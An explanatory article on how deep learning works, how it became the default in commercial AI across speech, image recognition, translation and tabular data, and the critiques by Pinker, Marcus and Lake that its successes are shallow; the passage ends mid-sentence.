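# The rise of deep learning in the 2010s and the dispute over whether its advances are shallow

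## How deep learning works and what it replaced

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs by training neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units, on large collections of examples. During the 2010s it became the default technique in commercial artificial intelligence (AI). Critics, among them the cognitive scientists Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, argued that its successes were narrow, brittle and achieved by brute force, and did not lead toward general intelligence.

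Marcus set out his case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), where he described deep learning, as people mostly used it, as essentially "a statistical technique for classifying patterns". *Solutions to problems with deep learning* (2018) quotes this line with approval. It is a reasonably fair description of how deep learning worked at the time. The dispute is over how far such a technique can go, and how it works matters to that question.

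### Units, layers and weights

A unit is a small calculation that takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a number specific to that connection) and adds up the results. Most units also add a constant, the bias, and then apply a simple fixed function to the total. According to a 2015 review in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, the most popular such function at the time was the rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

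A layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same inputs. The outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the network's answer, for instance one score for each kind of object that a photograph might show. The layers in between are hidden layers. In symbols, a layer computes

a′ = f(Wa + b)

where a is the list of numbers coming from the layer below, W the table of weights, b the list of biases and f the fixed function. The function f looks like a detail, but without it extra layers would add nothing. If one layer doubles its input and the next triples it, the pair multiplies by six, and a single layer could have done that. The bend at zero is what lets a stack of layers compute things that one layer cannot.

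### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights are set to small random numbers. If they all started equal, every unit in a hidden layer would get exactly the same correction, as Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*. Because the weights are random, the network's first outputs are worthless. A loss function expresses the gap between the output and the desired output, or target, as one number. Squared error is a common choice.

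Gradient descent then reduces the loss in small steps. For each weight, the training program calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. These rates together are the gradient. The program moves the weights a little way in the direction opposite to the gradient, and a number called the learning rate scales the move.

One unit with two inputs and no bias or activation function is enough to show a training step. If the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.3, the output is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.7. If the target is 1, the squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The gradient for each weight is 2 × (output − target) × input, which is −1.2 for the first weight and −0.6 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first weight becomes 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56 and the second becomes −0.3 + 0.03 = −0.27. The first weight changes twice as much because its input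 is twice as large, which gives it more effect on the error.

| | First weight | Second weight | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| After one step | 0.56 | −0.27 | 0.85 | 0.0225 |
| After two steps | 0.59 | −0.255 | 0.925 | 0.0056 |

Each step here halves the distance to the target. With a learning rate of 0.2, the output would overshoot the target, jumping from 0.7 to 1.3 and back forever.

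Real networks do the same with far more weights. LeCun and colleagues estimated that a typical system in 2015 had hundreds of millions of weights and a similar number of labelled examples. Practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which averages the gradient over a small batch of examples instead of all of them, adjusts the weights, and repeats with new batches until the average loss stops falling. In the late 1990s, many researchers expected this method to get stuck at poor settings of the weights that no small change could improve. LeCun and colleagues report that this is rarely a problem with large networks, and that training nearly always reaches solutions of very similar quality whatever the starting point.

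The unit in the example had a target of its own. A hidden unit has none, since nobody says what its output ought to be, and its weights affect the loss only through the layers above. Backpropagation deals with this by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backward:

1. Run the example forward through the network and keep every unit's output.
2. At the output unit, compute how fast the loss changes as the unit's total changes. This is the unit's error signal. In the example above it is 2 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.6.
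3. Go back one layer. For each unit there, multiply the error signals of the units it feeds by the connecting weights, add them up, and multiply by the slope of the unit's own fixed function. Repeat down to the first layer.
4. The gradient for any weight is the number that enters the connection times the error signal of the unit at its far end.

Suppose the input of 2 in the example had come from a hidden unit that multiplied an input of 4 by a weight of 0.5. The rectified linear function has a slope of 1 for positive totals, so the hidden unit's error signal is 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3, and the gradient for its weight is 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2.

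Michael Nielsen's textbook chapter *How the backpropagation algorithm works* shows why backpropagation is fast by comparing it with the obvious alternative, which is to nudge each weight in turn and measure the change in the loss. For a network with a million weights, that alternative takes a million and one forward passes per example, while backpropagation gets the whole gradient with roughly the computation of two. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which made the procedure famous, also pointed out that hidden units trained this way come to represent important features of the task without anyone specifying those features.

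### What "deep" means

"Deep" refers to the number of layers in a network, not to depth of thought. In the technical sense, a "shallow" network has few layers, but critics who call deep learning shallow mean something else. In 2015, LeCun and colleagues described networks with 5 to 20 layers. ResNet-50, an image network widely used in the following years, has 50.

Layers help because many things consist of parts that have parts of their own. In a network trained on photographs, the first layer typically responds to edges at particular places and angles. The second responds to arrangements of edges, the third may combine these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers respond to whole objects. An edge detector that helps recognize dogs also helps recognize cars, so the higher layers can reuse what the lower ones compute.

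LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may be nearly identical. A classifier has to ignore the large difference between the two Samoyed photographs and detect the small one between the dog and the wolf. A single weighted sum of pixels cannot do this, but several layers can, because each may discard some irrelevant variation and sharpen some relevant detail.

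Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) point out in *Deep Learning for AI* that deep networks often do better on new cases than shallow networks with the same number of weights, so size alone does not explain the benefit of depth. They believe the benefit comes from the reuse of features.

### What engineers used around 2010

Before deep learning took over, a person usually decided what a program should look for. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) described a widely used way of finding people in images. According to the lecture slides *Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)*, the method takes a patch of 64 by 128 pixels and measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel and in which direction. It divides the patch into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and sorts the directions in each cell into nine bins. It then slides a window of two by two cells across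 the patch and joins the counts from every position into one list. With 15 × 7 window positions, four cells per window and nine bins per cell, the list contains 3,780 numbers. A support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary leaving the widest gap between two classes, then learns to separate "person" from "no person" using those numbers.

Hand-designed image descriptions worked well. Dalal and Triggs used them to separate pedestrians from other images almost perfectly on the existing test set, so they had to build a harder one. ImageNet, a large image-recognition contest, began with the same approach. Its organisers report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the winners in 2010 and 2011 both fed hand-designed descriptions to support vector machines, and that a deep network won in 2012.

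Speech recognition involved more steps. Engineers first converted each short slice of the sound wave into a few coefficients, using a fixed formula designed to discard whatever didn't help distinguish sounds. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a sum of bell curves, scored how well each slice fitted each possible fragment of a speech sound. A hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of unseen states with a probability for each transition, then found the most likely sequence. Hinton and colleagues, writing for four research groups, said the mixture models were so successful that any new method had trouble beating them. The deep networks they reported on replaced only the mixture models and left the hidden Markov model in place.

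The leading translation systems used phrase tables. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) describes one built from European Parliament proceedings in German and English. Software matched up the words in each pair of sentences, collected the short phrases that corresponded, and counted how often each translation occurred. The German "es gibt" literally means "it gives", but the table would pair it with "there is". The 320,000 sentence pairs yielded about 3.15 million phrase pairs of up to four words. To translate a sentence, the program cut it into phrases, looked them up, tried different orders, and kept the version with the best combined score from the phrase probabilities and a separate model of likely English word sequences.

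Koehn and colleagues also tried keeping only phrases that form a grammatical unit. This removed more than 80 percent of the table and made the translations worse, because phrases like "there is" and "with regard to" are useful even if they are not grammatical units.

Some commercial software followed hand-written rules instead of learning from data. In *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!*, Chiticariu, Li and Reiss (2013) found that such rules dominated information extraction (pulling names, dates or prices out of text) in industry, while academic researchers thought them a dead end. A rule might label a capitalised word after "Dr." as a surname, for example. People can read and correct such a rule, but someone has to write it and its exceptions.

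Deep learning mostly replaced other statistical systems, not systems that reasoned with logic. The earlier vision, speech and translation systems also learned from examples, but they relied on features designed by engineers, which deep learning now found through training. Much of the older expertise lost its value. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) recalls that his earlier textbook took twelve years to write and was partly obsolete when it came out in 2018.

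### Kinds of network and kinds of training

A convolutional network is designed for images and similar grids of data. Each unit takes input from a small patch, and units at different positions share the same weights, so the network can detect a pattern anywhere once it has learned it in one corner. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels of a grey image needs nine weights however large the image is, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 200 by 200 image needs 40,000. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers summarise each neighbourhood, for example by keeping only the strongest response, which makes the network less sensitive to small shifts in position.

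A transformer is a network in which each element of the input, such as a word, can use information from any other. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of the other words, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", the word "was" can take most of its information from "dog", even though "cats" is next to it. A transformer stacks many layers of this operation, which developers call attention.

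A modern language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It gives a probability to every possible continuation, and a program can write with it by picking one, adding it to the text and running the model again. Earlier language models counted short word sequences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are a trillion possible three-word sequences, most of which never appear in any collection of text, and counts for "Tuesday" don't help predict "Wednesday". A neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training gives similar words similar lists, so training on text about one day of the week also improves its predictions about the others.

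Pretraining is a first round of training on plentiful data, usually without human labels, before a shorter round on the target task. For text, the network predicts missing or following words, and the text itself supplies the answers. A human label provides little information by comparison. Choosing one of a thousand categories conveys at most about ten bits, according to the formula that Bengio and colleagues give.

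In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score, and the training procedure makes the actions that scored well more likely. People have to supply a way of judging results but not the right answers. A score carries little information, so training can require an enormous number of attempts.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further, often by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including earlier steps, so it can use partial results and do more computation on hard problems than on easy ones. In 2021, Bengio and colleagues still described deep learning as in its infancy for tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps.

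### Training error and generalisation

Training error is the loss on the examples used to set the weights. Generalisation is correct performance on other examples, and a low training error does not guarantee it.

The unit with two weights shows why. If its training continues, the weights settle at 0.62 and −0.24, the output is exactly 1, and the training error is zero. But weights of 0 and 1 would also fit the example, following the rule "ignore the first input and copy the second". If this is the true rule, the right answer for new inputs of 4 and 1 is 1, but the trained unit gives 2.24. Adding this second case to the training data would correct the error, since only one pair of weights fits both cases. A large network has vastly more weights, and many different settings may fit all its training examples.

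A network overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training examples and so does worse on new ones. Hinton and colleagues describe the drawbacks of the usual remedies. Developers can penalise large weights, or stop training once performance on held-out examples begins to fall, but both methods take away much of the network's power. Very large training sets preserve that power but make training expensive.

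Researchers measure generalisation with a test set kept out of training. They usually draw it from the same source as the training data, so a good score shows that the network can handle new cases of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about cases that differ in kind from the training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Bengio and colleagues, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, concede that the best systems tend to do worse when they move "from the lab to the field".

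## How deep learning became the default in commercial AI

Deep networks took a clear lead on major benchmarks in speech recognition in 2011 and image recognition in 2012. A benchmark is a task with fixed test data and scoring, so different groups can compare their systems on it. By 2016, when Google built its new translation system on deep networks, large technology companies were using them in many products. The number of deep learning papers and patents grew very fast, although only a small share of AI patents mentioned deep learning in 2016. Older methods still performed better on tables of business data until the mid-2020s.

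### Speech recognition

Switchboard is a benchmark of recorded telephone conversations. Its usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speakers said. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reported that a deep network cut this rate by about a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 percent.

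The network that Hinton and colleagues describe had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each, and its developers trained it on 309 hours of speech. Its input was a short slice of sound, along with the five slices before it and the five after. For each slice, it estimated the probability of each of several thousand fragments of speech sounds. A hidden Markov model then assembled the fragments into words, as in the older systems.

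More than half of the improvement came with the network's extra layers, as tests of simpler versions showed. With one hidden layer and no neighbouring slices, the error rate was 29.4 percent, which was worse than the older method. Adding the neighbouring slices lowered it to 25.7 percent. Spreading the same number of weights, about 45 million, over seven layers lowered it to 19.6 percent, and smaller refinements produced the remaining gain. The older method could reach 18.6 percent, but only with nearly seven times as much speech, adjustments for individual speakers and several passes over each recording.

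Switchboard was also the most favourable of five comparisons that Hinton and colleagues collected:

| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Error, older method | Error, deep network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 33% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
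| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The Bing figures are the percentage of sentences with any mistake, while the others are word error rates. In the Google comparison, the deep network made fewer errors even though the older system was trained on much more data. On YouTube videos the deep network still made almost one error for every two words, so speech recognition was far from solved. But in all five comparisons, the deep networks did better than older systems that specialists had spent years tuning.

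Slowness was an obstacle to commercial use because a deep network uses nearly all its weights for every slice of sound. One network needed 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech. Engineers cut this to 0.21 seconds, without losing accuracy, by storing each weight in eight bits and using fast instructions on an ordinary processor. Seide (2013), in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, reported that deep networks had by then reduced Switchboard errors by over 40 percent, and called this arguably the largest gain any single technology had brought to the field.

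### Image recognition

In the ImageNet contest, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. A system could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 the winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image descriptions.

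The winner was a convolutional network with 60 million weights and biases, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit took input from the whole layer below. The network was too big for the memory of one graphics card (made for video games and able to do many multiplications at once), so the team split it across two. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images.

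Even 1.2 million images were too few to prevent overfitting in a network of this size. The team dealt with this partly by training on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, since a mirrored photograph of a leopard still shows a leopard. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step. Because a unit then can't depend on any particular other unit being active, it has to detect something useful in combination with many different sets of units.

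The 15.3 percent figure came from averaging the outputs of seven networks, two of which the team had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network without the extra images scored 18.2 percent, which would still have won by eight points. The runner-up had also averaged several classifiers. Depth also mattered, since removing any one convolutional layer made the results worse, even though each held no more than 1 percent of the network's weights.

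In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that shortly before it first appeared, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most researchers in the field thought such a system had to be carefully designed by hand, based on a detailed understanding of the task. The reviewers were right that a trained network explains little about vision, but wrong to expect that this would limit its performance.

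The field changed direction quickly. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that four entrants used graphics processors in the 2012 contest, and that 110 did in 2014, almost every entrant that year. A 22-layer network reached a top-5 error of 6.7 percent in 2014, according to *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015). The 2015 winner got below 5 percent, which researchers described as better than human accuracy, though that comparison covers only the contest's task of choosing among 1,000 labels.

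### Translation

Deep learning took longer to become the default in translation. Neural systems existed before 2016, but they were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of a sentence. Phrase-based systems were still better when both were trained on very large datasets.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described the replacement for Google's phrase-based system. An eight-layer encoder turned the source sentence into lists of numbers, and an eight-layer decoder wrote the translation one piece at a time, using attention to draw on the relevant parts of the source. Both were recurrent networks, which process a sequence in order and carry a memory from one step to the next. The system split rare words into common fragments, so "feud" became "fe" and "ud". Google also stored numbers at lower precision and used its own chips to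 make translation fast enough for a live service.

People fluent in both languages scored translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The neural system closed 60 percent of the gap between the phrase-based system's scores and those of human translators. The result is usually summarized as a 60 percent drop in errors, though nobody counted errors.

| Direction | Share of gap closed | Phrase-based | Neural | Human |
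|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 87% | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 |
| French to English | 83% | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 |
| English to French | 64% | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 |
| Spanish to English | 63% | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 |
| Chinese to English | 60% | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 |
| English to Chinese | 58% | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 |

From Chinese to English, for example, the score rose by 0.569, which is 60 percent of the earlier 0.942 gap with human translators. Measured against a perfect score of 6, the shortfall fell by only 25 percent, from 2.306 to 1.737. Google's measure is defensible, since human translators did not score 6 either. The test used isolated and fairly simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, 500 for each language pair. Wu and colleagues left longer passages and especially difficult cases for later work. Even so, the neural system did better than the older one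 in all six directions.

### Why companies adopted it

A company with several AI products used to need different expertise for each one, since knowing how to describe the shape of a pedestrian was little help in translation. Deep learning let one set of skills, tools and machines serve many products. The Microsoft researchers applied their training recipe for Bing voice search, unchanged, to Switchboard. Wu and colleagues used the same implementation for every language pair, without language-specific adjustments. In an epilogue to their reprinted paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and many other companies had deployed deep networks widely.

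Deep learning also made good use of data that large companies already had. In the Bing experiments, doubling the labelled speech from 24 to 48 hours raised the share of sentences that the network got entirely right from 69.6 to 71.7 percent. Hinton and colleagues describe how engineers at Google ran the company's existing transcription software over thousands of hours of recordings to produce labels for training its replacement. For translation, Google's internal collections were between a hundred and a thousand times larger than the public ones for the same languages, so a university group that copied the design of Google's network still could not match its training data.

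Deep learning also became easier to adopt. Krizhevsky and colleagues published their code for running convolutional networks on graphics cards, and Google released TensorFlow, the software framework it used to train its translation system. Such frameworks compute gradients automatically, so developers can describe a network's layers without programming backpropagation themselves. The number of projects mentioning deep learning on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rose from 43 in 2014 to 3,276 in 2017, according to the *Technology Trends* report on AI from the United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO, 2019).

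A pretrained network saves still more work, because a developer can take one that someone else has trained and do only a short second round of training, called fine-tuning. Its edge detectors are as useful for sorting X-rays or factory parts as for sorting dogs. A company could therefore build an image classifier without a million labelled photographs or paying for the full training run. Falling computing costs made the remaining work cheaper.

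The necessary skills were scarce at first, and large companies bought smaller ones to get them. A few months after Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition, Google acquired the small company they had founded. WIPO counted 434 acquisitions of AI companies since 1998, 53 percent of them since 2016. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many buyers wanted deep learning in particular. In a comment published with the figures, Kazuyuki Motohashi of the University of Tokyo wrote that researchers who had published on AI at public institutions later appeared on company patents, either because they had changed jobs or because they held both posts at once.

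Expertise also developed outside American companies. The Chinese Academy of Sciences held the most patents that explicitly dealt with deep learning, and Chinese universities held most of the other large collections. Among companies, Baidu held the most.

### Papers and patents

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), published in *MIT Technology Review*, tracked the words in the abstracts of every paper in the artificial intelligence section of a large open archive from 1993 to November 2018. By the early 2000s, researchers were moving from hand-written rules to machine learning, and words like "logic" and "rule" became rarer while "data" and "network" became more common. Neural networks then competed with several other kinds of machine learning, including support vector machines, until the 2012 ImageNet result, after which they became far more common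 than the others. The archive holds only a fraction of all AI research, as Hao notes, so the trend is more reliable than any exact share.

Hao also suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end. The argument came from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who said that a different technique had dominated each decade: knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks in the 2010s. Domingos expected the 2020s to follow the same pattern. One example per decade was not strong evidence for a forecast, and so far the pattern has not continued. The leading language models of 2026 are still deep networks, although transformers have replaced recurrent designs like the one Google adopted for translation.

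Patents are a rough measure of commercial interest. WIPO identified about 340,000 AI inventions in patent applications published between 1960 and early 2018, and 40 percent of them involved machine learning. Deep learning was the fastest-growing technique. *The IP behind the AI boom* (Nurton, 2019) reports that applications mentioning it rose from 118 in 2013 to 2,399 in 2016, about a twentyfold increase, while applications in all fields of technology grew by 33 percent.

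The growth started from almost nothing, however. WIPO counted 20,195 patent applications related to machine learning in 2016, and deep learning appeared in only about 12 percent of them. Older techniques were still attracting applications too. Expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, and fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, drew between 1,500 and 2,000 in 2015 and 2016, and both were growing.

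The 12 percent figure probably understates how common deep networks were. WIPO counted "neural networks" as a separate category, and many applications in that category may have involved networks with several layers. Inventors may also have used deep networks in products without mentioning them in their patents. Still, in 2016, benchmarks and the products of the largest companies supported the claim that deep learning dominated commercial AI, but patents did not.

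The ratio of scientific papers to patents shows that AI became more commercial. In 2010 there were eight papers on AI for every patented invention, and by 2016 there were three.

### The exception: tables of business data

Much commercial data comes in tables. A bank may have a row for each customer and columns for age, income, postcode and missed payments, and want to predict who will default on a loan. For years the best tools for this were collections of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about the columns, such as whether income is below a certain amount, and each path through the questions ends in a prediction. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. XGBoost and CatBoost are popular gradient boosting programs.

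In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn and colleagues tested whether deep learning had caught up with tree-based models. They compared the two on many tables and accounted for the effort of tuning each, since a method can look better simply because its users tuned it more. Tree-based models remained ahead on medium-sized tables, even without counting the networks' slower training.

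*Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, lists several advantages that tree-based models have over deep networks on tabular data. Trees can use categories such as job titles directly, whereas a network needs them converted into numbers. They cope better with missing values and with sharp changes, such as a rule that treats customers differently from the day they turn 65. They also train quickly, and people can more easily see how they reach a decision, which matters to a bank that must justify refusing a loan. Deep networks are probably also at a disadvantage because tables lack the structure from which they gain most. A network can reuse one pattern detector all over a photograph, but not across the columns "age" and "postcode".

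Earlier neural networks for tables usually started from random weights and learned only from the table at hand. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, is a transformer pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. An analyst gives it a new table in which some rows have known answers and others do not, and it fills in the missing answers in one pass, without changing its weights. It has learned a general way of making predictions from tables, much as a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its input. In the *Nature* paper, it beat the tree methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

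Later versions handled larger tables. The technical report *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) reports results on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real tables with up to 100,000 rows. TabArena's organisers chose the tables from 1,053 candidates. In a single pass, the new version outperformed every other model on the benchmark, including tree methods that had been tuned and combined.

*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 all of the top ten methods on TabArena were either pretrained networks for tables or AutoML systems, which automatically choose, tune and combine several kinds of models. The newest TabPFN led AutoGluon, a leading AutoML system, by 130 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, while taking a fifth of the time. That lead means winning about two comparisons out of three, so a company could still find that AutoGluon works better on its own data.

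The results also hold in credit risk prediction, a typical business use. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, the strongest conventional method in its tests. TabPFN-3 predicted borrower defaults better on 13 of 14 datasets, and the size of the lender's losses better on 6 of 7.

The networks overtook trees by using knowledge gained from pretraining on other data. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) estimates that leading models of this type were pretrained on between 40 billion and more than 100 billion rows. CatBoost needs only the table being analyzed and performs very well with its default settings. A company that already uses it may gain too little from switching to justify the effort, so trees are likely to remain in use for longer than the benchmark rankings suggest.

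## What critics meant by calling its successes shallow

Critics did not deny that deep learning had improved speech recognition, image recognition and translation. Their complaint that these successes were shallow combined four different charges:

1. The advances rest on old ideas plus computing power.
2. Each system does only one thing.
3. Performance breaks down under small changes.
4. The systems capture surface statistics and not meaning.

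Marcus made all four criticisms in a talk on the website Edge, *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, but one can be true of something when the rest are not. Natural selection produced the human brain by trying random variations for millions of years, a simple method with a great deal of brute force, yet people can do many things, cope with small changes and understand what they say. A pocket calculator does only arithmetic, but it follows the actual rules of addition and is reliable even for numbers nobody has typed in before. A general-purpose computer can carry out any procedure a programmer can write down exactly, but one mistyped character may stop the whole program. A keyword search works on documents about any subject, and rewording a few sentences seldom breaks it, but it only matches and counts words.

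Proving one charge does not prove the others. For example, an article in MIT Technology Review correctly pointed out that the key ideas of deep learning were surprisingly old, and traced them to the 1986 paper on backpropagation. But the age of an idea does not limit what engineers can build with it. Some of the charges do support each other. A program that relies on surface patterns will probably fail when those patterns change, so brittleness is some evidence that a program has not grasped its task.

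### Pinker's argument

Pinker set out his view in a 2018 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Steven Pinker*, and in an essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. In both he was mainly arguing against the fear that AI might take over the world, and the limits of deep learning were one of his reasons. Taken together, his statements give this argument:

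1. Current AI systems work only on problems that meet five conditions. The inputs and outputs are well defined, huge training sets are available, the measure of success is immediate and precise, the environment does not change, and the task needs no stepwise, hierarchical or abstract reasoning.
2. Many of the successes come from faster chips and more data, not from a better understanding of intelligence.
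3. The systems can handle new examples that resemble their training data. They can do little with problems they were not set up to solve, and they are brittle even at those they were.
4. Neural networks are very good at finding statistical regularities, but most of them have no grasp of who did what to whom, or of what causes what.
5. Making a network bigger is not enough to give it structure and knowledge.
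6. Therefore current systems are nowhere near general intelligence (a concept that Pinker suspected of being incoherent), and the techniques behind them will not lead to sudden, runaway self-improvement.

The ImageNet contest meets all five conditions in the first premise. A photograph goes in and a label comes out, the training set is huge, the score is available at once, the photographs stay the same, and nobody has to reason in steps to tell a leopard from a dog. Most problems in life do not meet all five. Marcus's examples include how best to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, a problem that has no training set. Pinker similarly argued that although developers can train a network on a million examples of one problem, they do not have hundreds of thousands of problems like curing cancer to train it on.

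The first premise was already too strong when Pinker wrote it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go in 2016, learned partly from games against itself, where the result comes only after the last move. It also looked ahead through possible sequences of moves. Pinker could have replied that programmers wrote the look-ahead procedure by hand and the neural networks only helped choose and judge moves. That would defend the premise for neural networks, but his essay applied it to AI systems in general.

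Pinker told Fridman that nothing in principle prevents a silicon system from doing what a human brain does. People are neural networks too, he said, which natural selection had in a sense engineered. He was less sure that anyone would want to build an exact equivalent. People still make houses and furniture out of wood, he said, because copying all its properties in another material is not worth the trouble. He objected to the networks of the time and to the hope that size alone would improve them, but he allowed that a "suitably engineered" network might succeed.

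### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus gave a longer list of ten concerns in his 2018 appraisal, *Deep Learning*. Most of them fit under one of the four charges, though he did not group them that way. The table keeps his numbering.

| Charge | Marcus's concern | His example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old ideas plus computing power | 1. It needs a great deal of data | People can learn the invented word "schmister" (a sister aged between 10 and 21) from a definition |
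| Each system does one thing | 2. It is shallow and transfers poorly to new situations | A system trained on the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle |
| Small changes break it | 8. It presumes a largely stable world | Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu from web searches, missed the peak of the 2013 season |
| Small changes break it | 9. Its answers are good approximations but not fully trustworthy | Networks mistook lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs |
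| Small changes break it | 10. It is hard to engineer with | A system that works in some circumstances comes with no guarantee for others |
| Surface statistics, not meaning | 3. It has no natural way to deal with hierarchy | Language models treated a sentence as a string of words, not as clauses inside clauses |
| Surface statistics, not meaning | 4. It struggles with open-ended inference | A reader must tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" |
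| Surface statistics, not meaning | 6. It makes little use of prior knowledge | A network learned about falling towers from pixels, without Newton's laws |
| Surface statistics, not meaning | 7. It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary grow together, but neither causes the other |
| None of the four | 5. It is not transparent enough | Doctors may want to know how a system reached a diagnosis |

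Some of the matches are imprecise. Needing a lot of data is a drawback of the method, not evidence that its ideas are old. The Breakout result appears under transfer, but moving the paddle to a different height changes the game only slightly, so the result is better evidence of brittleness than of narrowness.

How much brittleness matters depends on the use. In his Edge talk, Marcus said that nobody minds if a program recommends three good books and one bad one, but a driverless car has to be right almost all the time. He later wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay in Nautilus, that deep learning is at its best when rough results will do.

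Marcus traced many of his concerns to the way networks do well on inputs close to their training examples but badly on those further away. He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, and then tested them on odd ones. The networks copied some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network answered 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so no training example required a 1 in the last place. The rule "copy every digit but the last, and put 0 there" fits the training examples as well as "copy every digit" does. A person would assume that every digit should be copied, and Marcus wanted machines to have some way of making the same assumption.

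His conclusion was milder than one might expect from the length of the list. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". He wrote that the mathematics of deep learning was not at fault, and that researchers should keep the technique as one tool among many and combine it with systems that manipulate symbols.

### What Lake and colleagues proposed

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) focused on what machines would need beyond pattern recognition. It contrasted recognising patterns, which is enough to predict a label or a score, with building models of the world, which people can use to explain what happened, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan.

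One of their main examples was Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned Atari games by reinforcement learning. It practised Frostbite for the equivalent of 924 hours and reached less than 10 percent of the level of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 96 percent, but they too needed far more practice than a person. Two of the researchers watched an expert on video for two minutes, played for at most 20 minutes, and scored about as well as the professional or better.

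People can also change their goal. Someone who knows Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or try to beat a friend by only a few points. The DQN would have needed retraining, because its weights linked images directly to the actions that raised the score. A player with a model of the game can use the same model to plan for a different goal.

Lake and colleagues drew their missing ingredients from research on how people learn:

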